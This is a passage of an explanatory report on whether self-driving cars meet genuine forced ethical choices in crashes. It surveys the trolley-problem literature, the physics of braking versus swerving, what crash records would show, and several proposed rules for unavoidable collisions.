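# Ethical choices in self-driving car crashes: whether they arise and what the incident records show

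## What counts as an ethical choice in a crash

A self-driving car is a car with an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all of the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, without relying on a human to take over. Since the early 2010s, philosophers and engineers have argued about what such a car should do when it cannot avoid hurting someone. They debate whether the software should put its passengers or the people outside first, and whether it should consider how many people each choice would hurt. Critics reply that cars will not face such situations, so the answers matter little.

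For years neither side had much evidence, because automated cars on public roads mostly carried a test driver. Now Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and NHTSA, the US federal road safety agency, collects crash reports from companies that run such cars. Searching those reports for ethical choices requires a definition of the term, and writers on the subject have meant at least three different things by it.

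### Who is driving

The industry takes its vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It sorts driving automation into levels according to what the human still has to do. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the human has to supervise throughout. SAE calls Levels 1 and 2 driver support. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in some conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and a human has to be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system drives alone within limits, often a bounded area, and has to bring the car to a safe stop without help if something fails. At Level 5 the system drives alone without such limits.

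*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE document, states the distinction that matters for a layperson: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Someone reading a phone while a Level 2 system steers is therefore still the driver, though a negligent one. According to NHTSA, every car now on sale in the United States requires the driver to pay attention.

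The cars on the other side belong to fleets. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, puts Waymo's there. SAE's formal definition of an automated driving system takes in Level 3 as well, but a Level 3 car keeps a human in reserve, and the question of what the machine should do is cleanest where no such human exists. (Older papers can mislead here. In 2014 NHTSA used a scale of its own that stopped at Level 4, which then meant a car able to drive itself for a whole trip.)

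Automatic emergency braking, now common on ordinary cars, sits outside the scale altogether. SAE leaves it out because it acts only for a moment and does not relieve the driver of anything. In a self-driving car, on the other hand, avoiding crashes and softening them is part of the system's normal work, and the same loop that carries the car through a quiet street also has to carry it through an emergency:

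- Sensing: cameras, radar and laser scanners feed software that lists the objects around the car, with a position, a speed and a best guess at what each one is.
- Predicting: the software estimates where each object could be over the next few seconds.
- Planning: the motion planner generates possible paths for the car, scores them and picks one.
- Acting: the system turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration.

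The loop then starts again, many times a second. Its weak point is prediction. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) cites figures showing that a passenger car at 100 km/h needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry about eight. To drive with perfect safety, the software would have to predict correctly what everyone nearby will do throughout that time, which no software can do.

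### From the tram to the bridge

Most of this literature builds on a thought experiment by the British philosopher Philippa Foot in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on the first and one is on the second, and anyone on the track the tram takes will die. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one workman.

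Foot compared the tram case with that of a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by having an innocent man executed. Both choices trade one life for five, but most people readily accept steering the tram towards the one person and are appalled by the execution. Foot argued that the driver's duties not to injure the five and not to injure the one are of the same kind, so he should do the least injury possible. The judge, she said, would be injuring one person in order to aid others, and the duty to aid is weaker than the duty not to injure. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the puzzle the trolley problem, and philosophers have been inventing variants ever since.

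Foot also noted that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, since he might find a foothold at the side of the tunnel. This uncertainty matters a good deal for cars, but she set it aside to isolate a principle.

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, presents the problem as a road crash with uncertain outcomes. In an example adapted from Gary Marcus, an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car could swerve left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving nobody else. It could hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash for both vehicles. It could also try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus driver corrects in time, nobody is hurt, but the bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely, and otherwise the vehicles collide off-centre, which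 is more dangerous than a head-on crash. The software can only estimate these outcomes. It would need the likelihood of each, a measure of how reliable its sensors are, and a way to compare different kinds of injury. Goodall asks whether it should matter that the bus is empty, carries three people, or carries children.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, retells the story with two options: brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. This version looks much more like Foot's tram, but it leaves out the gap on the right, the one option that might have left everybody unharmed.

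### Three things people mean

A *forced choice* is a real situation in which harm to someone is unavoidable but the car can still choose who is harmed. Suppose a runaway lorry is closing in from behind, and the self-driving car can only get out of its path by side-swiping the car in the next lane. Staying in its lane would injure its own passengers, while moving over would put the people in the other car at risk instead.

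A *risk trade-off* is a driving decision that lowers one road user's chance of harm and raises another's before any crash is certain. Goodall's example is crossing the centre line to give a cyclist more room, which makes the cyclist safer and anyone coming the other way slightly less safe. Human drivers do this daily without thinking of it as ethics. Keeling cites another case from the literature, how hard to brake when approaching a crossing where a pedestrian might step out. Nearly all such decisions end with nobody hurt, so they don't appear in crash reports.

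An *advance design decision* is a setting, threshold or rule that engineers fix before the drive and that determines how the car acts in an emergency. Goodall describes a manoeuvre that traffic researchers call the flying pass, in which a driver approaches a stopped queue at speed and darts into an empty turning lane at the last moment. From inside the queue, this looks the same as an imminent rear-end collision. A car that took evasive action every time would do so many times a day, which would itself be dangerous. Engineers therefore have to decide how threatening an approach must look before the car reacts, and that decision also determines how the car behaves when the driver behind fails to turn.

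The two kinds of choice can overlap. If a car does face a forced choice, its response follows from logic that people wrote and tuned "months or years ago", in Goodall's phrase, whereas a human driver decides on the spot. A forced choice therefore always involves an earlier design decision. But a design decision can also cause harm without a forced choice, as when a badly chosen threshold leads to an injury in a crash where the car had no alternative victim. Most of the confusion in this debate seems to come from failing to distinguish the two. When one writer denies that cars ever pick victims and another answers that engineers make moral decisions all the time, both may well be right.

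### A test for a forced choice

Of the three, the forced choice is the one people picture and the one whose existence is in dispute. A crash contains one only if four things are true together:

1. Harm to someone is unavoidable.
2. At least two manoeuvres are physically reachable.
3. Those manoeuvres would harm different people.
4. The system has the time and the perception to tell them apart.

Many terrible crashes meet only one requirement for an ethical choice, which is that harm is unavoidable. Goodall imagines an automated car waiting at a red light, with vehicles on every side, as a distracted lorry driver is about to hit it from behind. No software could prevent that collision. The car could creep forward to reduce the impact, but the same people would be hit whatever it did. If there were no vehicle alongside, the car could move out of the way without hitting anyone. If a cyclist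 were there instead, the car would have to choose between staying in the lorry's path and hitting the cyclist, provided that its sensors had detected both early enough for the planner to compare the options.

Perception is easy to overlook because thought experiments take it for granted. A real system may detect something in the path to its left without determining whether it is a person or a bin. Even when it classifies a pedestrian correctly, it has to predict whether she is about to step into the road. If the software could not detect in time that steering left would hit a person, then steering left may have been a grave error, but it was not a choice to hit that person rather than someone else.

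The test is looser than the definition philosophers use because it does not require the car to know the outcome of each action. For Keeling, a trolley case has four features: the car must choose one of two actions, it knows what each will bring about, each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and the interests of those parties cannot all be satisfied. One of his examples shows how demanding the knowledge requirement is. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let the motorcyclist slide into the crowd, killing them, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but leaving the crowd unharmed. The car must know where the skid will end, that the people there will die, and that a second impact will deflect the motorcycle safely. No planner has this information. If the test required known outcomes, no crash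 in the records could qualify, and the critics would be right by definition.

The four-part test therefore does not require certainty, as long as the system can tell which people each manoeuvre would probably hurt. It also allows more than two options. However, it requires that the car can physically perform the manoeuvres and that the system has time to compare them, both of which are assumed in a thought experiment.

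Without a requirement of certainty, the term "unavoidable" becomes slightly less precise. In Goodall's bridge example, the bus might swing back, so harm is not strictly unavoidable. The sensible reading is that harm counts as unavoidable when every available manoeuvre is highly likely to injure someone. The bridge example meets that definition, though not by a wide margin.

### Inevitable collisions and the room to choose

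The first part of the test corresponds to a precise concept in robotics, the inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines this as a state from which a robot will eventually hit a fixed or moving obstacle whatever path it follows. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the simple example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. The vehicle has not yet hit the wall, but it has too much momentum to avoid it.

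In an inevitable collision state, every path the car can take ends in a collision, but it may be the same collision on every path. The car boxed in at the red light and the car in front of the wall are both in this state. A forced choice also requires that different paths harm different people.

A car cannot always avoid states in which a collision is inevitable. Goodall notes that even perfect sensing cannot guarantee this, because human drivers, pedestrians and animals do unexpected things; a planner can only keep the probability low. A car in such a state often cannot recognise it either. LaValle explains that a common type of planner does not compute the region of inevitable collision, because the calculation is too complicated.

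What LaValle does show is how the region grows, and the answer is with the square of speed. The reason is the braking distance. A car that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* takes *v/a* seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed on the way, so it covers

d = v²/2a

A car braking firmly on a dry road, at 7 m/s², stops in about 4 m from 17 mph (7.6 m/s) and about 29 m from 45 mph (20.1 m/s). The higher speed is 2.6 times the lower, but the stopping distance is seven times as long. These distances exclude reaction delay. Half a second of delay adds 4 m at the lower speed and 10 m at the higher.

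If the tyres can also push the car sideways at 7 m/s², the car takes about three quarters of a second to move over by 2 m, roughly its own width, at any speed. In that time it travels about 6 m at 17 mph and 15 m at 45 mph. These numbers are idealised, since a real car needs a moment to build up sideways force and cannot brake at full strength while it does so. At 17 mph the car can stop in less distance than it needs to swerve clear, so if braking cannot save the person in front, steering cannot either. Unless two people are standing almost shoulder to shoulder, there is nobody to choose between. The stopping and swerving distances are equal at about 24 mph, or at a somewhat higher speed for a real car.

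Above that speed, there is a range of distances at which the car can't stop for a person but can still steer around them. At 45 mph, this range applies to someone who appears between 15 m and 29 m ahead, and the choice to swerve then also involves anyone in the next lane. The range is narrow, and the car crosses it in about 0.7 seconds. A half-second delay in sensing and planning moves it to between 25 m and 39 m without shrinking it. With that delay, the car can neither stop for nor steer around someone who steps into the road 20 m ahead, and it hits them at about 36 mph even under full braking.

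## Philosophical arguments over whether forced choices will happen

In theory, any car going faster than about 25 mph has a range of distances at which it can no longer stop for a person but can still steer around them. Philosophers argued through the 2010s about whether a real car would ever meet one person in that range and another in the only other path. They had very few driverless crashes to go on, so they reasoned from physics, from how engineers build cars and from what human drivers already experience. Some of their arguments don't address whether the situation occurs.

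### Goodall's objections and replies

Goodall expected self-driving cars to face forced choices, and in 2014 he answered nine objections to studying them. Four of the objections concern whether the choices will arise.

One argument that forced choices won't happen rests on the hope that self-driving cars will almost never crash. Goodall considers three possible futures. In the first, the systems have faults, as every engineered system has had. Hardware breaks, software contains bugs, sensors misidentify objects and planning software makes errors. In the second, the cars work perfectly but share the road with human drivers, whom nobody can predict reliably. In the third, every car is perfect, but the cars still have to deal with deer, pedestrians and cyclists. The United States had 256,000 crashes with wildlife in 2000, along with 73,000 involving pedestrians and 51,000 involving cyclists.

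Later events have supported this reply, since self-driving cars do crash. But it establishes only the first part of the four-part test, that harm is unavoidable. A car that hits a deer on an empty motorway has crashed without having to choose between people.

A more careful objector accepts that cars will crash but denies that many of the crashes will pose hard ethical questions. Goodall answers that any risk raises ethical questions, and that driving always involves risk. Google's early self-driving team, for instance, had to ask what the car should do if a cat, a deer or a child ran into the road. Goodall adds that a trolley case is in one way easier than real driving, because it involves a single decision with known results, while a car has to act without being sure what is around it. All of this may be true, but the objection was about forced choices, which could be extremely rare even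 if risk trade-offs are everywhere.

Another objection is that human drivers seem to go their whole lives without choosing whom to hit. If forced choices were common, court decisions and newspapers should contain many examples. Goodall replies that people make ethical decisions in traffic without noticing, for instance when they speed, and that Americans drive 4.8 trillion km a year, so "novel situations requiring ethics should emerge steadily". Speeding is a risk trade-off too, so this doesn't answer the objection either. A better reply would be that human crashes are poor evidence either way. A driver with one second to react brakes or swerves mostly by reflex, and afterwards neither the driver nor a court can easily work out which other paths were open and who was in them. A self-driving car can log what its sensors detected, so a crash that would seem like bad luck with a human driver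 might look like a choice with a machine.

The remaining objection is that the law will settle what the car should do. Goodall borrows an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a tree branch blocks the lane. A sensible driver checks for oncoming traffic and crosses the double yellow line, but a car that followed the law to the letter would wait until somebody cleared the branch. Legislators could write an exception, but they would then have to define words like "obstruction" and "safe" for software that can't identify its surroundings with complete certainty. Goodall concedes that enough laws of this sort would solve the problem. Forced choices would still arise, though, and legislators instead of engineers would have decided in advance how the car responds.

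### How rare is too rare

The rarity of forced choices is a weak objection on its own, and Himmelreich (2018), the most careful of the sceptics, does not rely on it. In a footnote to *Never Mind the Trolley*, he points out that even rare situations are certain to occur in the long run, and that engineers have to make the car do something in an unavoidable collision whether or not one ever happens. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, add that even if nobody wrote a rule for the situation, the general set-up of the car's controls will determine how it reacts.

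Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* reports a calculation by Samuel Schwartz. People drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, on some estimates. If a trolley case came up once in every 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year, but someone who travels 10,000 miles a year would meet one every 1.2 million years on average. The rate is invented for illustration, so neither result is an estimate. The calculation shows how an event can be too rare for any passenger to worry about and still happen several times a day worldwide.

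### The argument from control

Himmelreich tries to show something stronger than rarity, namely that the conditions for a trolley case get in each other's way. The collision has to be unavoidable, and the car has to have a meaningful choice over who bears the harm. Himmelreich calls these conditions unavoidability and control, and goes through the ways in which they might come about together:

1. *Something in the car fails.* Failures in such a car tend to come together, so a fault serious enough to make the collision unavoidable has probably also taken away the car's ability to choose.
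2. *The car works, and a person appears while it is going slowly or is still far away.* The car has time to choose. But the harms are unequal, since the pedestrian might die if the car hits them, while a passenger whose car drives into a wall might only be injured.
3. *The car works, and a person appears while it is going fast or is already close.* Now either person might die, so the harms are equal. But at a speed high enough to make the passenger's death certain, the car probably cannot do much about where it goes.

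Himmelreich concludes that "[c]ontrol over a vehicle and unavoidability of collisions do not travel well together", but acknowledges that this depends on engineering facts the paper cannot settle.

Himmelreich's argument is less clear-cut than other people's summaries of it. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) summarizes it as saying that a car going fast enough to make a crash unavoidable will not be able to choose in time. In Keeling's summary, a car slow enough to decide is unlikely to face such a dilemma. But Himmelreich grants that in the slow case the collision may be unavoidable and the car may have a choice. For that case, Himmelreich objects that unequal harms make for a bad thought experiment, because a reader's intuition then mixes up who should suffer with how much suffering there should be.

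That is a reasonable complaint about thought experiments, but it hardly matters to whether forced choices will happen. The options in a forced choice must harm different people, but the injuries need not be equal, so one can still arise with Himmelreich's slow car.

The premise about failures is plausible for a total loss of power or computing, but less so for partial faults. Himmelreich accepts that failures are unlikely to be perfectly correlated. If a car's brakes fail but its steering still works, it cannot stop but can still choose where to go. However, Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that brake failures on modern vehicles are rare and seldom come without warning, and that a self-driving car should require servicing long before a brake failure becomes likely.

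The premise about fast cars depends heavily on Himmelreich's example, a choice between a pedestrian and a passenger. The car body protects the passenger, so both are in mortal danger only at high speed. A pedestrian in one path and a cyclist in the other would be in comparable danger at any speed.

There is also no sharp line between slow and fast speeds, because the range of distances at which a car can swerve but not stop widens gradually. With the same idealised grip as before (7 m/s² for braking or steering), that range is only half a metre at 25 mph. At 30 mph, the car can steer around someone 10 to 13 m ahead but cannot stop for them, and at 35 mph the range is 12 to 17 m. These speeds and distances are ordinary in a city, but the ranges are small enough that a person would be unlikely to appear inside one.

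Short sight lines can force a choice on the car or leave it no time to make one. A child who runs out from behind a parked van may appear inside the range, with no earlier moment at which the car could have braked. But at 35 mph, half a second of sensing and planning moves the range out to between 20 and 25 m. On a street lined with parked cars, many people will step out closer than that, and the car will hit them whatever it does. Himmelreich seems mostly right about those streets.

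The control argument leaves out danger that comes from another vehicle's speed. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, imagine a self-driving car with five passengers when a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for it. A head-on collision would kill all five, but the car can swerve onto the pavement on its right, where an elderly pedestrian is walking. The lethal speed can come entirely from the truck, so the passengers could be about to die even if their car is travelling at 15 mph with full control over its own movements. If forced choices do happen, they seem most likely to happen this way.

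### Steering while braking

Davnall gives the sceptics a different argument, based on physics. She considers a properly serviced car that will hit something whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves while braking, where neither object is a vehicle on the road. She argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky, so the options are never evenly matched and the dilemma does not arise.

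Braking and steering draw on the same limited tyre grip, and a tyre pushed past that limit slides and grips even less. A car that swerves must therefore either brake less, and hit whatever it hits at a higher speed, or risk a skid. A skidding car may spin, and cars protect people far worse from the side than from the front. Davnall cites figures for impacts at 30 mph in which 3% of drivers died in frontal crashes and 25% when something struck the side of the car. She also quotes research that found a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than double the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h.

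How much braking a swerve costs depends on how far away the person is. Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so in the simplest model they combine by Pythagoras:

a²(braking) + a²(steering) ≤ a²(maximum)

A little steering then reduces braking very little. For example, a car at 45 mph might begin to act when a person is 20 m away, with grip that limits braking and steering combined to 7 m/s². If it brakes in a straight line, it hits the person at 25 mph. If it brakes at 6.5 m/s² instead, it has about 2.6 m/s² left for steering, just enough to move 2 m sideways before it reaches the person. It passes them at 27 mph and would hit somebody standing in the next lane at about that speed. The two people face almost the same impact, which looks a lot like a dilemma. At 16 m, the swerve needs much more of the grip, and the car would hit the person ahead at 30 mph or the person in the next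 lane at 35 mph.

This argument treats the car as a point on an even road, but a real car may arrive at an angle or cross a patch of gravel. Davnall argues more convincingly that the car cannot know most of this beforehand. To swerve safely, it would need to know how much grip the road has along the whole path, how high the kerb is and whether the grass verge hides a ditch. It would also need to know where people are and predict where they will move. Its sensors view a crowd from the side and may miss anyone standing at the back. If schoolchildren have run into the road, some may jump back onto the pavement just as the car heads there.

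The case for braking in a straight line is good whenever a swerve would only exchange one victim for another, but weaker when ten people are ahead and one is to the side. Davnall answers that the car often could not count them, though that will not be true on every street. Her conclusion is also about what the car should do in such an emergency, and does not show that the emergency will not occur. A manufacturer that takes her advice decides in advance that the risk will fall on whoever is in front. A car that brakes into a pedestrian for this reason may therefore have met all four parts of the test for a forced choice.

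Davnall also limits her solution to single-vehicle situations. She calls Nyholm and Smids's truck case perhaps the hardest of those it leaves out. The car's braking does not slow the truck.

In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) likewise argues for braking as the default. The article responds to a 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who hold that the public has to decide "who to save and who to kill". Hölzer invents an engineer called Technico to ask whether anyone could build what they recommend, and complains that people wrongly assume a car able to drive itself in one environment will do equally well in others. The same caution applies to the sceptics, because a fleet's lack of forced choices on mapped city streets would be weak evidence about fast rural roads, where the gap between swerving and stopping distances is far wider.

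### Whether it matters if they happen

Other critics object more to the use of trolley cases than to the prediction that they will occur. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues (2020) argue that the cases are too contrived to be of practical use and are the wrong method for making decisions about safety. They conclude that the cases should not inform engineering or policy. Only the objection that the cases are contrived has much to do with what happens on the road. An engineer could believe that forced choices happen every week and still think that detecting pedestrians earlier would save more lives than any ranking of victims.

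Two of the same authors did make the factual claim for a general audience. In *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, Anthony and De Freitas (2019) wrote that self-driving cars are not likely to face forced-choice dilemmas, and suggested that publicity for the research may be feeding public distrust. They accepted that engineers may teach a car to put more effort into detecting and avoiding pedestrians than parked cars, and that this is an ethical choice, which this report calls an advance design decision. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) moved from criticism to proposing an alternative in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, which counts everyday driving behaviour among the parts of the system that matter ethically.

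Keeling sets out the reasoning behind such dismissals as an argument with two premises:

1. Trolley cases are relevant to dilemmas in which somebody is bound to be harmed and the car has to distribute the harm.
2. Self-driving cars will not encounter dilemmas like these.

The conclusion is that trolley cases are irrelevant to the design of self-driving cars. Defenders of trolley cases usually attack the second premise with examples such as the bus on the bridge. Keeling grants it for the sake of argument and shows that the conclusion still does not follow. It needs a further premise, that a type of case is relevant to design only if cars will really encounter it, and Keeling thinks that this premise is false. The comparison is with the ideal gas law,

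PV = nRT

which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of a gas, with R a constant. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law is a good guide to many real ones. Keeling argues that an imagined crash can be useful in the same way, because it isolates one morally relevant property, such as the difference between killing someone and letting them die, that real crashes have in a messier form.

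Comparing trolley cases to the ideal gas law gives them somewhat too much credit. Chemists trust the law because they have tested it against measurements of real gases and know roughly where it becomes inaccurate. Nobody can check a moral judgement about an imaginary crash against a measured right answer, so further argument is needed to show that such judgements apply to real streets.

Keeling also uses trolley cases to argue against an earlier draft of *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, in which De Freitas, Anthony and George Alvarez wrote that the main safety goal of any driver is to avoid harm. If harm were all that mattered, he replies, a surgeon ought to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, which most people find appalling. The example counts against the view that only harm matters, but it is less clear that it counts against De Freitas and his co-authors, since avoiding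 harm can be a driver's main *safety* goal without being the only thing that matters morally. Keeling agrees with them that trolley cases will not help anyone build a car that avoids crashes better, but he compares the complaint to blaming a hammer for being bad with screws.

Keeling's reply does not help settle whether forced choices will happen. He grants the second premise, and his argument would work equally well if they happened daily or never. It therefore gives no reason to expect any in the crash records, and their absence would not refute it.

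### Known outcomes and mere chances

Nyholm and Smids, who are sceptics of a different kind, assume that self-driving cars will have unavoidable collisions but doubt that the trolley literature is a good guide to handling them. First, many people decide the car's behaviour together and in advance, while the person at the trolley switch decides alone and on the spot. Second, real crashes raise questions of moral and legal responsibility that trolley cases leave out. Their third reason concerns risk and has drawn the most detailed reply.

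Nyholm and Smids return to their example of the truck and list what would be uncertain. The car might identify the type of truck and its empty weight, but not its load. The truck driver might steer back into lane or start braking half a second before the impact. The passengers' chances depend on their ages, their health and their seat belts. The pedestrian might step out of the way. Trolley cases have none of this uncertainty, and Nyholm and Smids argue that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known facts. Many people think it would be wrong to swerve into the pedestrian if that were certain to kill him, but many of them might well think it right if it carried a 1% chance of killing him and would save five passengers.

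Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk. The car does not know which of several situations it is in: the truck may keep coming, or it may swing back. For each action *a*, one lists the outcome *x* it would have in each situation *ω*, multiplies the moral value *u* of that outcome by the car's degree of belief *cr* in the situation, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = cr(ω₁)·u(x₁) + cr(ω₂)·u(x₂) + …

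The best action is the one with the highest total. Uncertainty affects the beliefs, but somebody still has to supply the values, and Keeling thinks trolley cases help with that.

Some made-up numbers for the truck illustrate his point. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the truck will keep coming and kill all five passengers if the car stays in its lane, and that swerving would certainly save them but has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. Staying would cause three expected deaths and swerving 0.9, so a car that counted all deaths equally would swerve. But if killing a bystander is four times as bad as letting a passenger die, swerving counts as 3.6 deaths against 3 for staying, and the car should stay in its lane. Better sensors would make the 60% and 90% estimates more accurate, but they could not determine whether killing a bystander is four times as bad as letting a passenger die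 or equally bad.

Keeling's answer assumes that one can decide how good or bad the outcomes are before dealing with the risk. Davnall denies this, using Barbara Fried's example of a city considering whether to build a sports stadium. Any large construction project carries a small chance that someone will die. If the planners ranked outcomes first, they would have to ask how much sport is worth a human life, but the question they will actually argue over with the builders' union is how much to spend on safety. Nyholm and Smids add that it can be wrong to impose a risk on someone even when no harm results, and there is no obvious way to include that wrong in a score for final outcomes. Keeling could probably include it, because he defines outcomes broadly enough to cover facts about how people acted. But then some of the values in his formula would depend on judgements about risk, and trolley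 cases cannot supply those values because they contain no risk.

Uncertainty can keep a crash from being a forced choice. If the car's estimates are so vague that either manoeuvre could turn out harmless or fatal, the crash fails the fourth part of the test, and the car's action is closer to a gamble than a choice. The unknowns that Nyholm and Smids list suggest that many candidate crashes would fail for this reason.

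### Crossings and left turns

Several of the sceptics think the important ethical questions arise in ordinary traffic. Himmelreich's examples are a pedestrian crossing with a poor view, a left turn across oncoming traffic and a busy junction. He made the same case to general readers in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018), which the World Economic Forum published.

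These situations look easy because people handle them intuitively. A driver who is unsure whether a pedestrian will cross slows down. An engineer has to specify how much to slow down, and the answer depends on whether another car is close behind and on how likely pedestrians are in that neighbourhood at that time of day. Himmelreich argues that copying human drivers would not solve the problem, because studies have found that drivers' willingness to give way varies with the pedestrian's age and race and with local income.

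The other difficulty is that a setting in a self-driving car applies to every car with that software at every crossing, whereas how one person approaches a crossing makes almost no difference overall. Suppose a slightly lower approach speed prevents one collision in every 100 million approaches. No human driver would make enough approaches to notice the difference. A fleet that made ten billion approaches a year would hit 100 fewer people, but its passengers would lose a little time on every trip. Somebody has to decide whether the added safety justifies the delay. Himmelreich also argues that because damages in American injury cases depend partly on the victim's lost income, a company that wanted to limit its liability would have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones.

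Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, agrees that other design choices matter far more morally, and thinks the mathematics of how the cars learn makes this clear. Goodall moved in a similar direction. Himmelreich notes that by 2016 Goodall was criticising trolley cases for assuming certainty and offering only two options, and was recommending risk management instead.

This is the most convincing part of the sceptical case because it doesn't rely on unlikely scenarios. But it is an argument about priorities. A left turn that a car makes millions of times can matter more than a forced choice it faces once, even though the forced choice can still happen.

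### What crash records should show

The positions imply different things about what crash records will contain:

- If Goodall and Nyholm and Smids are right, the records will sooner or later include a crash in which the car could have taken either of two paths with different people in them. Another driver's mistake will probably have started it.
- If Himmelreich's control argument is right, unavoidable crashes will mostly involve a car that had failed or had no time to act. Where the car did have time, the alternatives will have differed greatly in how much harm they threatened.
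- If manufacturers follow Davnall, cars will brake hard in a straight line in almost every emergency that involves no other vehicle. A forced choice and a crash with no alternative will then look the same from outside, unless the record also shows who was in the next lane and whether the car had detected them.
- If the ethics is mainly in ordinary driving, it will be hard to see in any single report. It might appear over many crashes, for instance as more injuries to pedestrians at left turns than a more cautious setting would have caused.

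The sceptics' prediction is the hardest to confirm, because finding no cases proves little until the mileage is enormous. At Schwartz's made-up rate of one trolley case per 12 billion miles, the expected number in Waymo's reported 271.3 million miles is 0.02. Even if investigators with perfect information found none in those miles, the usual 95% upper limit for an event that has not yet occurred (three divided by the distance driven) would still allow one every 90 million miles. If the world's 12 trillion annual miles of driving were like Waymo's, that would allow up to about 130,000 cases a year.

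## Proposed rules for an unavoidable collision

Philosophers have proposed several rules for what a car should do when a collision is unavoidable, and the rules conflict even in simple cases. Most of them give different answers in the following case, which is adapted from a puzzle in the online magazine Zócalo Public Square.

A self-driving car with one passenger is crossing a junction on a green light. A motorcyclist without a helmet runs the red light and ends up directly ahead, too close for the car to stop. A second motorcyclist, who is wearing a helmet and obeying the law, is in the lane to the left, and there is a wall to the right. The car will brake whether or not it swerves. Suppose the unhelmeted rider would have a 50% chance of dying if hit, the helmeted rider would have a 30% chance if hit, and the passenger would have a 10% chance if the car hit the wall. The figures are invented,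 but their order is plausible because a car body protects people better than a helmet does.

### Minimise total harm

The most familiar rule is to take the path with the lowest total expected harm, weighting each possible injury by its probability. If only deaths count, the totals are 0.5 expected deaths for the unhelmeted rider, 0.3 for the helmeted rider and 0.1 for the wall, so the car hits the wall. With four passengers, each facing the same 10% risk, the total for the wall rises to 0.4 and the car hits the helmeted rider instead.

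This rule counts everyone equally and minimises the expected number of deaths. But it could make a car carrying four people hit the one motorcyclist who took the precaution of wearing a helmet. Goodall objects that a harm-minimising car would also prefer to hit a vehicle with a high safety rating, so people who bought safer cars would be more likely to be hit. Patrick Lin adds that motorcyclists would have a reason not to wear helmets, and he compares such crash software to a targeting algorithm.

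Defenders can answer by forbidding the software to use certain facts. A car that ignored helmets would treat the two riders alike. If there were no wall and the car chose between them at random, it would cause 0.4 expected deaths per crash instead of 0.3, so fairness to helmet wearers would mean one extra death, on average, in every ten such crashes. It is also hard to decide which facts to forbid. Goodall cites research showing that, in car crashes, a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age. Many people would be disturbed if a car used those facts, but ignoring them would also lead to more deaths.

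Adding up harms causes a different problem when many small harms outweigh a large one. Kauppinen (2020), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or start a rock slide that will crush a thousand empty parked cars, together worth millions. Kauppinen thinks the driver should start the slide. He therefore counts a harm only if it is close enough in seriousness to the worst harm at stake.

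Despite these objections, Goodall recommends harm minimisation as a first step, provided that engineers, lawyers and ethicists agree on the rules in public. The rules would treat death as worse than injury and injury as worse than property damage, and would protect vulnerable road users first.

### Put the passengers first

A car that always puts its passengers first would never steer into the wall to spare others, even with only one person on board. If it must hit one of two riders, and one wears a helmet and the other doesn't, it has no reason to choose one over the other, because the helmet makes little difference to the people inside the car.

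One argument for this rule is that a manufacturer may have a special obligation to its passengers, which Keeling says trolley cases leave out. The other argument is commercial. Goodall asks who would buy a car that might protect a stranger at the expense of the buyer's own family. If self-driving cars prevent enough crashes, a car that favors its passengers could save more lives than an impartial one that people refuse to buy.

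Applied strictly, though, the rule would have the car kill a motorcyclist to spare its passenger a broken wrist. Lin points out that the safest thing for a car to hit is usually the lightest, so a car programmed to protect only its occupants would hit a child rather than an adult. A milder version gives the passenger's life extra but not absolute weight. In the example, hitting the wall remains the best option until the passenger's life counts for three times as much as the helmeted rider's. Any particular multiple is hard to justify on principle. Goodall also worries that a manufacturer could hide a large multiple in a neural network, where outsiders would find it only by analysing crashes over many years.

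### Stay in lane

The philosopher Rob Lawlor argues that a self-driving car should not swerve if that would put anyone else at risk, even if staying in its lane will kill more people. Under this rule, the car in the example would brake and hit the unhelmeted rider. Davnall proposed a similar rule because of how tyres grip the road, but Lawlor's reasons are moral and would apply even if the car could swerve with perfect control.

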